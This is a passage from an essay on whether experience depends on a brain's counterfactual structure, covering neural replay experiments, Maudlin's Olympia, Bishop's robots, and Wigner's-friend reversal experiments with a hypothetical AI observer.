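A defender of computational functionalism can answer the first step fairly easily by saying that the clamp has destroyed the computation, so it is no surprise if the experience goes too. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) look for a replay that would make this answer harder to defend.

The researchers simulated a visual cortex of five neurons, *a* to *e*, each receiving signals from three of the others. Two input nodes feed neurons *a* and *b*. Green light turns on both nodes, which makes all five neurons fire. Red or blue light turns on one node, and only one neuron fires. The researchers use the network as a stand-in for whatever computation a functionalist thinks is responsible for an experience, without claiming that five neurons see anything. They invite readers to substitute their own computation.

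One kind of replay simply overwrites each neuron's voltage with the recorded value. The other monitors the neuron and corrects it only if it departs from the record. In simplified form, the amplifier injects

current = *g* × (*V*_recorded − *V*)

where *V* is the neuron's actual voltage and *g* sets the strength of the correction. If the neuron is already doing what the record prescribes, the current is zero.

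The table shows what happens when this second kind of replay uses the recording made under green light. (The blue row follows from the symmetry of the network.)

| Light | Neurons that fire without the replay | Neurons that fire with it | Neurons that need current |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | All five | *a* and *b* |
| Red | *b* | All five | *a* |
| Blue | *a* | All five | *b* |
| Green | All five | All five | None |

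In the last row, the amplifier is on but injects nothing. The light drives *a* and *b*, and these set off the others through their synapses, exactly as they would if the amplifier were unplugged. The amplifier changes only what would have happened under a different light. The network alone would respond differently to each of the four conditions, but the amplifier makes its response the same in all four. Gidon and colleagues call the device a counterfactual eraser because it erases the network's counterfactual structure, meaning what the network would have done had its inputs or internal states been different.

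This leaves the computational functionalist with a dilemma. A computation normally includes rules for inputs that don't occur. A gate that outputs 1 whatever its inputs isn't an AND gate, even when both inputs happen to be 1. By that standard, the replay has replaced the network's computation with a trivial one. If experience depends on the computation, switching on an amplifier that does nothing to the neurons can then change or abolish the experience. If the functionalist says instead that only the states the system actually goes through matter, then the overwritten brain and the scattered neurons would also have the experience.

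Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, follows that second path to its conclusion, arguing in a series of steps that if a brain works entirely by classical physics, it has no greater ability to produce experience than the act of writing out a certain very long number. He takes this as a reason to look to quantum mechanics, and challenges anyone who disagrees to identify the faulty step. A functionalist who cares about counterfactual structure could point to any step at which earlier states stop determining later ones.

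The green-on-green case is easier to achieve in a simulation than in a living brain, because the amplifier stays idle only if the network repeats itself exactly. Even the random spikes from the simulated input nodes have to be the same in both runs. Living brains amplify stray spikes, so a real brain would soon diverge from the recording, and the amplifier would have to keep correcting it. Gidon and colleagues accept that a replay in living tissue would have to cancel the noise present during the replay and substitute the recorded noise.

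The case is easy to arrange on a digital computer, though. A second processor checks each step of a program against a log of an earlier run and overwrites any step that differs. No step differs if the input and random seed are the same as in the earlier run. Gidon and colleagues work through a similar example with a Turing machine and conclude that the checker belongs to the machine's rules even if it never acts, because the rules specify what the machine would do in any situation.

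### Maudlin's idle machinery

Philosophers had found a version of this problem decades earlier. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that three claims can't all be true:

1. For any experience that a computation can produce, there is a program and an input such that any machine running that program on that input has the experience.
2. A system has an experience only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.
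3. What a system experiences over a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

He explains the third claim with the example of an inert object. Placing the object near a conscious system should not change the system's experience if the two don't interact causally.

To bring out the conflict, Maudlin designs a computer that runs on water, which he calls Olympia. Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations* describes a hose that moves past a series of tanks, filling empty ones and knocking the stoppers out of full ones. Maudlin arranges the tanks so that one fixed sweep of the hose reproduces every step an ordinary machine took on one particular input. By itself, the sweep is a trivial computation, because the hose would move the same way whatever the input had been.

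Maudlin then attaches backup machines, each of which can run the full program. If a tank is not in its expected state, a backup takes over from that point. The assembly now gives the right response to every input, so it counts as running the program. However, no backup moves on the original input. The first claim implies that the assembly has the experience, and the second implies that Olympia without her backups doesn't. But the water does the same thing in both cases, so the third claim implies that either both have the experience or neither does. Maudlin concludes that no acceptable computational theory of consciousness is possible. A mailing-list post, *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, credits Bruno Marchal with independently discovering a related argument in 1988.

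Maudlin doesn't rely on water and tanks seeming too silly to be conscious. He says he finds it no easier to understand how electrical impulses in neurons could give rise to a toothache than how water and tanks could.

Maudlin's idle machinery adds alternatives that the hose lacks, while the idle amplifier removes alternatives that the neurons had. Neither device is quite as inert as the object in Maudlin's example. The amplifier measures every neuron at every moment, and its own circuits behave differently when it is on. A backup machine needs some connection to its tank to be able to take over. A functionalist could therefore keep the third claim and say that the total physical activity isn't the same after all. That is true, but it's hard to believe that a little extra activity in a measuring device decides whether somebody sees green.

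### Deleting the branches nobody takes

A later exchange on the same question began with Hilary Putnam's argument that computation is far too easy to find, because with enough relabelling almost anything that keeps changing can match a run of any program. Alan Turing described a wheel that clicks through three positions, lights a lamp at the third, and stops if someone applies a brake. With the brake off, it goes 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A car's milometer counts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. If we label readings 1 and 4 "first position", 2 and 5 "second position", and 3 and 6 "third position", the milometer goes through the wheel's states in the right order.

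Chalmers answers that the milometer matches only one run. Nothing in it corresponds to the brake. To implement the wheel's computation, a system must also be one that would have stopped if the brake had been on.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects with a story about two robots. The first runs a complete program of the kind Chalmers requires and keeps reporting the colour of a red square it is looking at. An engineer deletes the unused branches of its program one by one until only a single sequence of steps remains. The robot carries on as before after each deletion. The end result is the second robot, and a relabelled milometer could go through the same sequence. If counterfactuals matter to experience, the first robot's experience of red must fade or stop at some point, although each deletion removed only code that wasn't running. Bishop finds this implausible. He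 concludes that both robots have the same experience or neither does, and since functionalists won't want to credit every rock with experiences, he thinks they should give up functionalism.

Bishop modelled the story on an argument by Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If the person's experience faded, they would still sincerely insist that red looked as bright as ever, and Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that a rational person could be so wrong about this. He says Bishop's case is different because the second robot isn't sensitive to its input and "merely acts like a clockwork toy". The person with chips can still notice things, answer questions and change their mind. The second robot would say "red" even if the square were blue, so it would not be surprising if it were wrong about its experience too.

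Bishop replies that losing sensitivity to input can't matter in itself. If a fault makes the first robot's image memory hold a red square permanently, the robot says "red" whatever is in front of the camera. But its program is intact and reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same.

He is probably right about that robot, but that doesn't settle the other case. Gidon and colleagues illustrate the difference with green glasses. Someone wearing them receives only green light, but their visual cortex still computes in the same way and would respond differently without the glasses. The jammed image memory is like the glasses, whereas deleting branches is like the replay in the cortex because it changes what the program itself would do.

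### What a functionalist can say

Some replies to Maudlin add a causal requirement for computation. One of them, *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 1991), argues that a system computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does. The contents of Olympia's tanks don't drive the hose, so on this account the machine isn't computing.

Under this requirement, the computation no longer takes place when the replay overwrites the neurons, because the light no longer causes the firing. When the amplifier sits idle under green light, the light does cause the firing, so the computation still takes place and the functionalist needn't say that an idle device abolished an experience. Similarly, the mains supply powers a hospital lamp even though a backup generator would keep it lit in a power cut.

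Gidon and colleagues mention a case with the same structure from the philosophy of action. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who decides to do something wrong, unaware that a device in his brain would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. He doesn't hesitate, so the device never acts. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible, even though he couldn't have done otherwise. If responsibility can depend on what actually produced an action, perhaps experience can depend on what actually produced a brain state.

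The functionalist then needs an account of causation that doesn't itself depend on counterfactuals. On the simplest account, the light causes the neurons to fire only if they wouldn't have fired without it, but with the amplifier on they would have fired anyway. Gidon and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a mechanistic view, on which a cause is whatever passes its influence along step by step.

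Hardcastle answers Maudlin differently, arguing that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. An algorithm for addition covers every pair of numbers, whereas an actual computation adds one pair. If experience accompanies actual computations, Olympia's unused backups seem much less important. But the functionalist still has to explain why replaying the same steps isn't another actual computation, and would presumably have to appeal to causation again.

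Other functionalists accept that counterfactual structure matters and try to specify which structure. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, require that a system's physical states follow the rules of a computation across all the inputs and disturbances the computation covers, not just along one recorded run. They also require that these states be real causal distinctions within the system rather than an observer's labels, and the milometer meets neither requirement.

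An earlier version of their theory identified a system's states by their future behaviour. Two states *x* and *y* counted as the same if

*b*_x(*w*) = *b*_y(*w*) for every sequence of future inputs *w*

where *b*_x(*w*) is the output the system gives after starting in *x* and receiving *w*. Kanai and Ma now think this is incomplete, because a giant lookup table can pass. For a device that receives 20 yes-or-no inputs in a row, a table with 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, could list the right final output for every possible sequence. The table would then be equivalent to a brain-like network that arrived at the same outputs through feedback. Their new version adds what happens when someone intervenes on the internal parts.

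How their view applies to the idle amplifier depends on whether the amplifier is part of the system. If it is, the structure has changed, and they would presumably accept that the experience might change too. If it isn't, one could say that the neurons keep all their dispositions and the amplifier only stops those dispositions from showing, as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. Gidon and colleagues reject the second answer on the functionalist's behalf, because the network can't reach most of its states while the amplifier is on. But it isn't obvious that a brain has lost its organisation if it would respond normally as soon as somebody switched off the device.

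Some people don't find the first horn of the dilemma absurd, either. According to integrated information theory, a brain can be conscious while all its neurons are silent, as long as they could affect one another. Gidon and colleagues agree that their replay would reduce consciousness according to this theory, and that this wouldn't refute the theory. They suggest that "natural" counterfactuals matter, such as how living tissue would respond to a change in temperature or acidity, and that nobody can erase these without changing the tissue. That would rule out consciousness in computers, but they offer it as an alternative to consider and don't derive it from the simulation.

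Kanai and Ma's main result is also conditional: if consciousness depends on a system's intrinsic causal organisation, anything with the same organisation has the same consciousness. Maudlin and Bishop deny that consciousness depends on this organisation, so no result about which systems share an organisation can answer them.

### Disturbing a recording

The clamped brain would fail Brownstein's test every time because the amplifier cancels any small disturbance. A digital chip that was working normally would also fail. An experimenter therefore can't use tiny disturbances to tell a recording from a working computation, and has to change something that the computation would respond to, such as the colour of the light. The five-neuron network then goes from five active neurons to one, while the replayed network keeps firing as if the light were green.

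What the experimenter disturbs also matters. A scratch on an old record can remove the word "red" from "I see red". Under Brownstein's rule, the lost word would suggest that the report was genuine, even though the scratch only damaged the record. Checking whether the damage spreads is more informative. Silencing neuron *a* in the working network under green light leaves only *b* firing, because the other three depended on both, whereas if someone erases *a* from a recording that overwrites each neuron, the other four fire exactly as before.

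A well-chosen disturbance can show whether a system's earlier states are producing its later ones, which is useful to know about any system that claims to feel something. But the disturbance tests how the system would behave if things had gone differently, and the dispute is about whether that matters. Someone who thinks experience depends on how a brain's activity actually comes about will say that the test gives the wrong answer for both Olympia with her backups and the brain with the idle amplifier. Olympia would respond correctly to a disturbed tank, although her activity on an undisturbed run is only playback. The brain wouldn't respond to a disturbance, even though its activity is entirely natural.

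The participant's button press also isn't evidence of whether she is seeing green during a full replay, because she presses the button either way. It is still evidence of what she saw when the activity was recorded, much as a voicemail saying "I'm awake" is evidence that the caller was awake when they left it.

The replay does not seem to be a decisive test of whether experience depends on neural activity or on cause and effect between neurons, although Gidon and colleagues call it one. Suppose the experimenters clamp only the visual cortex and leave the rest of the brain free, so that the participant can report normally. The free part receives the same spikes from the visual cortex as it did during the recording, so the participant will report "green" whether or not the clamped part contributes any experience.

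The same difficulty affects their suggestion about implants for blind people, some of whom see shapes and colours when electrodes stimulate the visual cortex. If experience requires neurons to influence one another, controlling too many at once might dim the experience. But if the implant exactly reproduced the visual cortex's normal output, the patient would still describe a clear picture.

Asking the participant about her experience after the replay wouldn't solve this problem. Once the clamp was off, her neurons would affect one another again and she could describe the last few seconds, but she would be answering from memory. If spikes form memories, the replayed spikes would have formed the same memories as the original ones, and she would remember seeing green.

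## An observer run backwards on a quantum computer

After the replay, the participant would still remember seeing green. Physically running her brain backwards to the moment before the light came on would undo that memory. Nobody can do this to a brain, but a quantum computer could in principle do it to an artificial observer running on it, and physicists have discussed that experiment since 1985. Unlike Brownstein's test, which reverses a simulation of the system that made the report, this experiment reverses the system itself.

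### Wigner's friend

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend in a sealed laboratory who measures a particle and expects to see one of two possible results. Wigner, outside, applies Schrödinger's equation to the whole laboratory and gets a superposition, a single wavefunction with one part in which the friend saw the first result and another in which she saw the second. He found this absurd because it implied that she had been in "a state of suspended animation" until he asked her what she saw (quoted in Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel, 2022, *A "thoughtful" Local Friendliness no-go theorem*). He concluded that conscious beings play a different role in quantum mechanics from measuring devices, and that the equations governing them cannot be linear.

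The friend will name one result whether or not Wigner was right, so asking her what she saw cannot test his view. To test it, an outsider would have to control the whole laboratory precisely enough to bring the two parts of the wavefunction back together. In 1985, David Deutsch described how this might work. He expected that machines would one day think as independently as people, and that one of them could "no doubt be persuaded to take part".

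### Deutsch's experiment with one qubit

A qubit is a quantum system that can be 0, 1 or a superposition of the two. Write |0⟩ for the state in which it is 0 and |1⟩ for the state in which it is 1. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. The qubit starts in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, and the observer is ready to look.
2. The observer looks. If nothing collapses, the joint state is (|0⟩|saw 0⟩ + |1⟩|saw 1⟩)/√2.
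3. The observer writes a note certifying that it knows the value and has only one value in mind, without revealing which.
4. The computer runs the observation backwards but leaves the note alone. The qubit returns to (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and the observer to its ready state.
5. Someone measures whether the qubit is in the "plus" state, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, or the "minus" state, (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.

The two parts of the wavefunction each contribute an amplitude of 1/2 to "plus", which adds up to 1. They contribute 1/2 and −1/2 to "minus", which cancel. Because of this interference, the result is always "plus". If the observer's look had collapsed the qubit, step 4 would return a plain 0 or a plain 1, and "plus" would come up half the time. The chance of twenty "plus" results in a row would then be about one in a million.

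Deutsch went further and concluded that the experiment would establish Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome occurs in some branch of the wavefunction. The observer has a record of having known just one value, but the interference needs both, so he argued that the observer must infer that several copies of itself had existed and then merged. But pilot-wave theory also predicts "plus" every time, because its wavefunction never collapses either, and it needs only one observer. The experiment could therefore rule out a collapse at the moment of observation, but it couldn't show whether there had been more than one observer.

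### What the note can contain

The note cannot mention the value. Let *s* measure the overlap between the note written after seeing 0 and the note written after seeing 1, so that *s* is 1 if the notes are physically identical and 0 if someone could always tell them apart. Then

*P*(plus) = (1 + *s*)/2

A note that gives the value makes *s* zero, and "plus" comes up half the time, just as if the qubit had collapsed. Anything else that retains a trace of the value after the reversal, such as a memory, a photograph or a stray photon, has the same effect. To get full interference, the experimenter has to erase every record of what the observer saw, including the observer's own memory.

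Only a statement that the observer saw something definite remains. Wiseman and colleagues regard this statement as worthless. If the observer really had one value in mind, they argue, thinking of a different value would leave different ink marks, at least at the atomic scale. To produce exactly the same marks each time, the observer would have to do something like press a button that prints a fixed message whatever it experiences.

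This goes slightly too far. A program could check whether its memory held a value and write "yes" if it did, and the note would then depend on whether the program had looked. But the note still wouldn't be evidence that the program's thoughts were definite. Quantum evolution is linear, so a program that writes "I have one definite value in mind" after seeing 0 and after seeing 1 must also write it when the qubit is in a superposition, whatever its state of mind is then.

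### A friend with thoughts

In Wiseman and colleagues' experiment, which doesn't use such a note, the friend is a human-level AI program called QUALL-E. A source produces two entangled qubits, meaning that their joint state can't be split into a separate state for each. One qubit goes to QUALL-E and the other to Bob, who is about a light-second away. QUALL-E looks at its qubit, thinks about the result and sends a message to Alice, who is nearby.

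Alice chooses at random between two procedures. In one, she reads the message and adopts QUALL-E's result as her own. In the other, she sends the message back unread and has the computer run in reverse to the point before QUALL-E looked at the qubit. She then asks QUALL-E to pass her the qubit untouched, and makes a different measurement on it. Bob chooses at random between two measurements of his qubit.

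Each result is +1 or −1. Let *A*₁ be Alice's result when she reads the message and *A*₂ her result after a reversal, and let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be Bob's results for his two measurements. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, write the inequality as

*S* = −⟨*A*₁*B*₁⟩ + ⟨*A*₁*B*₂⟩ − ⟨*A*₂*B*₁⟩ − ⟨*A*₂*B*₂⟩ − 2 ≤ 0

where the angle brackets mean an average over many runs. A short argument shows where the limit comes from. It assumes that QUALL-E had one definite result in every run, including those that Alice reversed, and that neither person's choice is correlated with QUALL-E's result or with anything at the other end.

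Take only the runs in which QUALL-E's result was +1. Then *A*₁ is +1, and the four averages can be regrouped as

−⟨*B*₁(1 + *A*₂)⟩ + ⟨*B*₂(1 − *A*₂)⟩

Since Bob's results are +1 or −1, the first term is at most 1 + ⟨*A*₂⟩ and the second is at most 1 − ⟨*A*₂⟩. Their sum is at most 2, so *S* is at most 0. The runs with −1 give the same limit. But quantum mechanics predicts that *S* can reach 2√2 − 2, about 0.83, if the reversal works.

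In 1969, John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt built on work by the physicist John Bell to derive an inequality of the same mathematical form. Experiments have violated it many times, but its derivation needs a further premise, such as that the results of all the measurements were fixed in advance. The argument here requires only observed results to be definite, so a violation would be harder to explain away.

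Wiseman and colleagues list six assumptions that cannot all be true. The first four imply the inequality, and the last two imply that someone could violate it.

| Assumption | Meaning | An approach that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Local Agency | A free experimental choice is uncorrelated with relevant events that no signal from it could reach | Pilot-wave theory |
| Physical Supervenience | Thoughts depend on physical events in a limited region, such as a brain or computer | A version of many worlds in which a non-physical mind follows one branch |
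| Ego Absolutism | My communicable thoughts are real without qualification, not just relative to a branch or an observer | Everett's many worlds |
| Friendliness | If a system displays independent cognitive ability at least equal to mine, the thoughts it communicates are as real as mine | Theories in which wavefunctions collapse spontaneously |
| Human-level AI | A digital computer can run it | Roger Penrose's view that human thought is not computable |
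| Universal quantum computing | It is possible at very large scale and high speed | Theories in which consciousness causes collapse |

Brownstein starts from pilot-wave theory, so he has already given up Local Agency and could accept a violation without difficulty. His alternative version, in which qualia select which set of particles to accompany, looks more like the second row.

Wiseman and colleagues refer to "thoughts" to avoid arguments about consciousness. Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, doubts that they can. He argues that their reasons for the assumptions work only if "thoughtfulness" means consciousness, or at least includes it. He also thinks the theorem needs a stronger assumption, because the number of thoughtful agents might change between phases of the experiment. If he is right about consciousness, Friendliness is much harder to accept, because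 it relies on a system's conversation, which is weak evidence that a language model feels anything.

A failure to violate the inequality might reveal more about consciousness than a violation. Laux and Cavalcanti mention that new physics may come into play with observers, as Wigner thought. To look for such physics, an experimenter could run QUALL-E and a mindless program with the same number of qubits and operations on the same machine. If the reversal worked for the mindless program but repeatedly failed for QUALL-E, something about QUALL-E would be interfering with ordinary quantum mechanics. Consciousness would be one candidate, but the experimenter would first need to rule out a subtle engineering fault.

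### Six hundred years for one thought

The computer would need an enormous number of qubits. Wiseman and colleagues assume that human-level AI needs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, and that each operation takes about 10,000 logic gates. A one-second thought then takes 10¹⁹ gates. The simplest way to make the gates reversible adds a spare bit for each gate, and allowing three qubits per bit brings the total to 3 × 10¹⁹ error-corrected qubits. Each error-corrected qubit might need 1,000 physical qubits.

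Many gates can operate at once, so the thought takes about 10¹¹ steps. Moving qubits around the machine and building the required gates raises this to 10¹⁴. At 189 microseconds a step, QUALL-E would need almost 600 years for a thought that takes a person one second. Bob would have to be hundreds of light-years away to keep his choice separate from the thought.

These are rough upper bounds. Wiseman and colleagues think that better error correction and faster hardware could cut the time by a factor of 10⁴ to 10⁶, and that exploiting the structure of the AI program could cut it by another 10³ or 10⁴. With the largest savings, the thought would take about two seconds, and with the smallest, about half an hour. *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), a NASA case study that Rieffel contributed to, describes the necessary computer and AI as technically feasible within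 the next decades. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) calls the experiment science fiction for the foreseeable future. The AI now seems much closer to being built than the quantum computer.

Experimenters have used much simpler friends. In 2020 Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues violated inequalities of this kind using the path of a single photon as the friend, though few people would call that an observer. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024) reports the first violations with friends larger than a single photonic qubit.

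Laux and Cavalcanti instead tried to make the friend behave more like an agent. One of their programs records a measurement result and switches a device on or off accordingly. Another uses a first result to predict a second, and a third uses the first result to set the size of a bet. All of them produced positive values of *S* on an IBM quantum computer. But errors in reading the friend's record make a positive value easier to get. If Alice misreads up to a fraction ε of the records, the limit rises from 0 to 4ε, so a value of 0.2 is a violation only if ε is below 5%. The experimenters also worked out the betting strategy beforehand, so the program itself does no reasoning. Laux and Cavalcanti don't claim that these toy agents are equivalent to human observers.

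### Was anything experienced?

In *What is it like to be unitarily reversed?*, Evans compares the reversed friend with a patient who is conscious during an operation but takes a drug that stops her remembering it. The patient's doctor remembers what happened, and the hospital has records. After a perfect reversal, however, there are no traces inside or outside the laboratory, and the friend has not even aged. Evans leaves open whether there is any fact about what happened to the friend.

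Evans still thinks the friend should care beforehand. If someone plans to torture her in the laboratory and then reverse everything, she has reason to be afraid. The philosopher Vanessa Carbonell argued that a patient should fear pain during an operation even if a drug will make her forget it, because her connection to the person who will feel it is the same with or without the drug. Evans applies this reasoning to the friend. The argument is persuasive if the friend will feel the torture, but it can't show that she will. Evans raises the possibility that measurement is irreversible by nature, in which case a friend who can be reversed never measured anything.

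In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks what happens if a quantum computer simulates someone's brain and then undoes the simulation. The person might have the experience once, twice (the second time backwards) or not at all. Aaronson suggests that they may not have it at all, because a conscious system may have to keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into large-scale records that nobody can undo. A quantum computer can reverse a thought only if no such record of it forms.

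This resembles Brownstein's idea that conscious systems amplify microscopic differences, but Aaronson doesn't expect consciousness to change the laws of physics. His account also handles simple amplifiers better, such as the tomato program in which a noise circuit determined the remarks. Engineers can describe that program completely at the level of bits and treat the noise as random input. Aaronson excludes any system with such a description, and considers it an open question whether brains have one.

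He admits that he has no convincing argument for the view in advance, and recommends it because it would settle many puzzles at once. He also accepts its strange consequence that whether a system is conscious now could depend on whether its records remain irreversible billions of years from now.

In a comment on the talk, Daniel Freeman imagines a sealed, reversible simulation of two copies of himself having a conversation. He cannot see how a copy's experience of it would differ from his own. A functionalist can argue that it wouldn't. Bennett's reversible computer gives the same answers as an ordinary one, and a reversible brain simulation would likewise respond to every question as the original would. If experience depends on functional organisation, being able to undo a thought shouldn't remove the experience.

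The functionalist can also answer Aaronson's question with "once". A program that adds 3 subtracts 3 when run in reverse, which is a different computation. Similarly, the reversed simulation goes from having seen the tomato to not having looked yet, and needn't count as seeing it again. Aaronson and the functionalist agree about everything the simulation would output, so none of its reports could decide between them.

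### Reading the report first

Brownstein's backward run takes place in a simulation, so the original report remains available to compare with the replays. To reverse QUALL-E itself, Alice must first choose whether to read its message. If she doesn't, the reversal destroys the only report of what it saw. If she then asked QUALL-E about the result, it would correctly answer that it had not looked yet. She could run it forward again, but she would have no earlier report to compare with the new one.

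If Alice reads the message before the reversal, she keeps the report but loses the interference. In Deutsch's single-qubit version, if the message is "0", the reversal returns a plain 0 instead of a superposition, as far as she can ever tell. Every undisturbed second run then produces "0" again. A small disturbance that gives the state |1⟩ an amplitude of 0.1 changes the answer only 1% of the time, because the Born rule squares the amplitude. By Brownstein's rule, QUALL-E is probably not conscious, but the report is this stable only because Alice read it before the reversal.
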